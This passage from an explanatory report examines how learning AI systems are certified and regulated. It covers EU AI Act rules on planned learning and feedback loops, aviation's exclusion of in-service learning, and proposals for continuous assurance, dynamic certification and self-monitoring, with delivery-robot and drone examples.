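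The provider of the delivery robot could document that its learned braking rate may vary between 0.5 and 2 m/s², and show that the robot is safe throughout that range. A later fall from 2 to 1 m/s² would then be a planned change, but a rise to 2.5 m/s² would not. A certified region of weights could serve the same purpose for a neural network. A provider who wrote only that the network "may learn from new data" would not seem to meet the rule, because the rule covers performance as well as the change itself.

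The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which gives the reasoning behind the rule, adds that the conformity assessment must cover the planned changes. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the Act lets the provider do this assessment itself, without an outside body, although biometric systems may need one. The provider can therefore set the limits of the learning and judge whether they are safe.

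Article 15 of the Act requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, or reduce them as far as possible. Suppose a hospital skips the biopsy whenever software like Fibresolve reports fibrosis, and the software later learns from that hospital's records. The software's reports will have helped determine the recorded diagnoses, so the records will tend to confirm its mistakes.

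#### When the rules apply

The European Union postponed these requirements in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, a year later. Article 43's rule on learning has no practical effect before those dates, because the rules that define high-risk systems start at the same time.

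Systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a system sold in July 2028 learns for ten years, it may be hard to tell when its learning has changed its design significantly.

The amendments also removed machinery, which would normally include the delivery robot, from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, reflecting the Act's provisions on design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 43, which contains the rule about planned learning, is not on that list, so the amendments do not ensure that the robot's provider can rely on that rule.

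Medical devices remain subject to both the Act and their own regulation. Freyer and colleagues say that manufacturers often sell devices with static models because of the cost of reassessing updated ones. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would add change plans to the medical device rules, but Parliament was still working on it in August 2026.

### Aircraft whose learning is finished

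Aviation regulators distinguish between systems whose learning ends before approval and systems that learn in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls these "learned" and "learning" AI in a 2024 roadmap. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers only models whose weights are fixed by the time of approval, as they are in the ACAS Xu networks.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In 2025 it was still a draft and covered only models that finish their training before approval.

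A practical reason for the exclusion is that if every aircraft in a fleet of 100 learned from its own flights, the fleet would soon have 100 different networks. A proof or test of one network would not cover the others, and a fault found in one aircraft might not exist in the rest. The learned agents on the X-62A, which engineers could replace within hours, are a weak precedent because that aircraft is a military research project with a safety pilot on board.

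The AI Act does not make learning in service acceptable in aviation either. Most of its requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission must take account of the Act's design requirements when it writes certain aviation rules. The 2026 amendments extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. The design requirements include the provision on feedback loops but not Article 43's rule on planned learning.

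### Renewing the approval while the system is in use

Some researchers want approvals to be revised throughout a system's life, as the system and its surroundings change. One proposal starts from the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence attached to each claim. Engineers usually maintain these arguments by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes, and an outdated case can look as convincing as a current one.

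Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose keeping the argument linked to its evidence. Their example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear storage facility. If the radiation exceeds one threshold, the robot slows down, and above a higher one it stops and waits for people to retrieve it. Under their proposal, the assurance case would work as follows:

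1. Before deployment, a model checker calculates results about the robot, such as the probabilities of different mission outcomes. A software tool turns these results into claims in the assurance case.
2. During operation, monitors check the assumptions behind each claim. If an assumption fails, or confidence in a claim drops below a set level such as 0.95, the claim is open again.
3. After an update or repeated alarms, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They renew the doubtful ones by proof, simulation or manual review, taking cost and importance for safety into account.

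Only the first stage has been built, and the robot is an illustration. The tool rewrites the relevant part of the argument when the properties or results from one model checker, PRISM, change. Engineers still have to link results from the other checker by hand. The tool also depends on someone updating the model. If the robot's battery ages and nobody does this, the results and the argument stay the same. The monitors in the second stage would have to detect the ageing.

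#### Approving a use and a place

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) suggests approving a system for particular uses in particular contexts and revising those approvals as evidence accumulates. It compares this to drug regulation, in which the FDA first allows limited use under close supervision and widens it later. Testing of an autonomous system begins in the laboratory, continues in real settings where engineers look for conditions that make the system fail, and ends with supervised ordinary use. A system can also move back to an earlier stage.

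Their example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, which is dangerous if a delivery robot is below. Let p be the probability that it loses the connection during a flight, and q the probability that it then lands on a robot. The risk per flight is

p × q.

Suppose that regulators accept a risk of one in 100,000 and that q is 1%. The drone may then fly wherever p is at most 0.1%. A suburb with p = 0.05% qualifies, but a city where buildings block the signal and p = 0.5% has five times the permitted risk. If landing on flat roofs cuts q to 0.1%, the city qualifies too. Designers can use this calculation to see which change would help before they build anything, but p and q still have to come from tests. By the rule of three, showing that p is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 flights without a lost connection.

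#### Letting the system check its own limits

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a system should monitor whether it is still within the limits of its approval. The paper calls this self-certification, although the system would not approve itself again after leaving those limits. The system would carry a safety model, which records the assumptions and limits from its approval, and a self model, which describes its parts and how they should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reported only ten times, the system could conclude that the sensor was faulty, tell its operator and rely on other sensors.

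The argument for this is that the system must otherwise either be recalled every time conditions change or keep running on assumptions that may be false. The Patriot battery at Dhahran shows the danger of letting it keep running. If the battery had compared its running time with the few hours its designers had assumed, it could have warned its crew on the first day.

### Who watches, and who sets the limits

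The main objection to renewed approval is that it moves trust from the original assessment to the monitoring and the people who choose the limits. A monitor can compare the system only with what its designers wrote down and what its sensors measure. Fisher and colleagues note that a sensor that reports on time but sends wrong data is often harder to detect. The delivery robot's self model would include its braking rate. If the robot learns that rate from its own stops, its estimate of 2.5 m/s² from the dry summer would pass a check for a minimum of 2 m/s², even on a floor where the true rate is lower. An independent measurement, such as a test stop on that floor, would be better evidence.

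People also have to choose the radiation thresholds, the acceptable risk per flight and the 10-point margin. Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that formal methods do not show how to model human values and acceptable risks. A company that profits from keeping its system in service has a reason to prefer loose limits, and under the AI Act it often sets and assesses them itself.

A monitor and a list of limits are much easier to inspect than a neural network that changes every night, as long as the monitor and the limits stay fixed and someone responds to the alarms. Bakirtzis and colleagues would gradually reduce supervision as people learn how the system behaves. If the system keeps learning, that knowledge can become outdated after supervision has been reduced, and then nobody may notice that the system needs more supervision again.

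Regulators could make some of this trust easier to check. The radiology review recommends that the FDA require standard reports on monitoring and retraining before it authorises a change plan. Freyer and colleagues ask the EU to define what evidence a manufacturer needs for a change outside its plan and what should trigger a new assessment.
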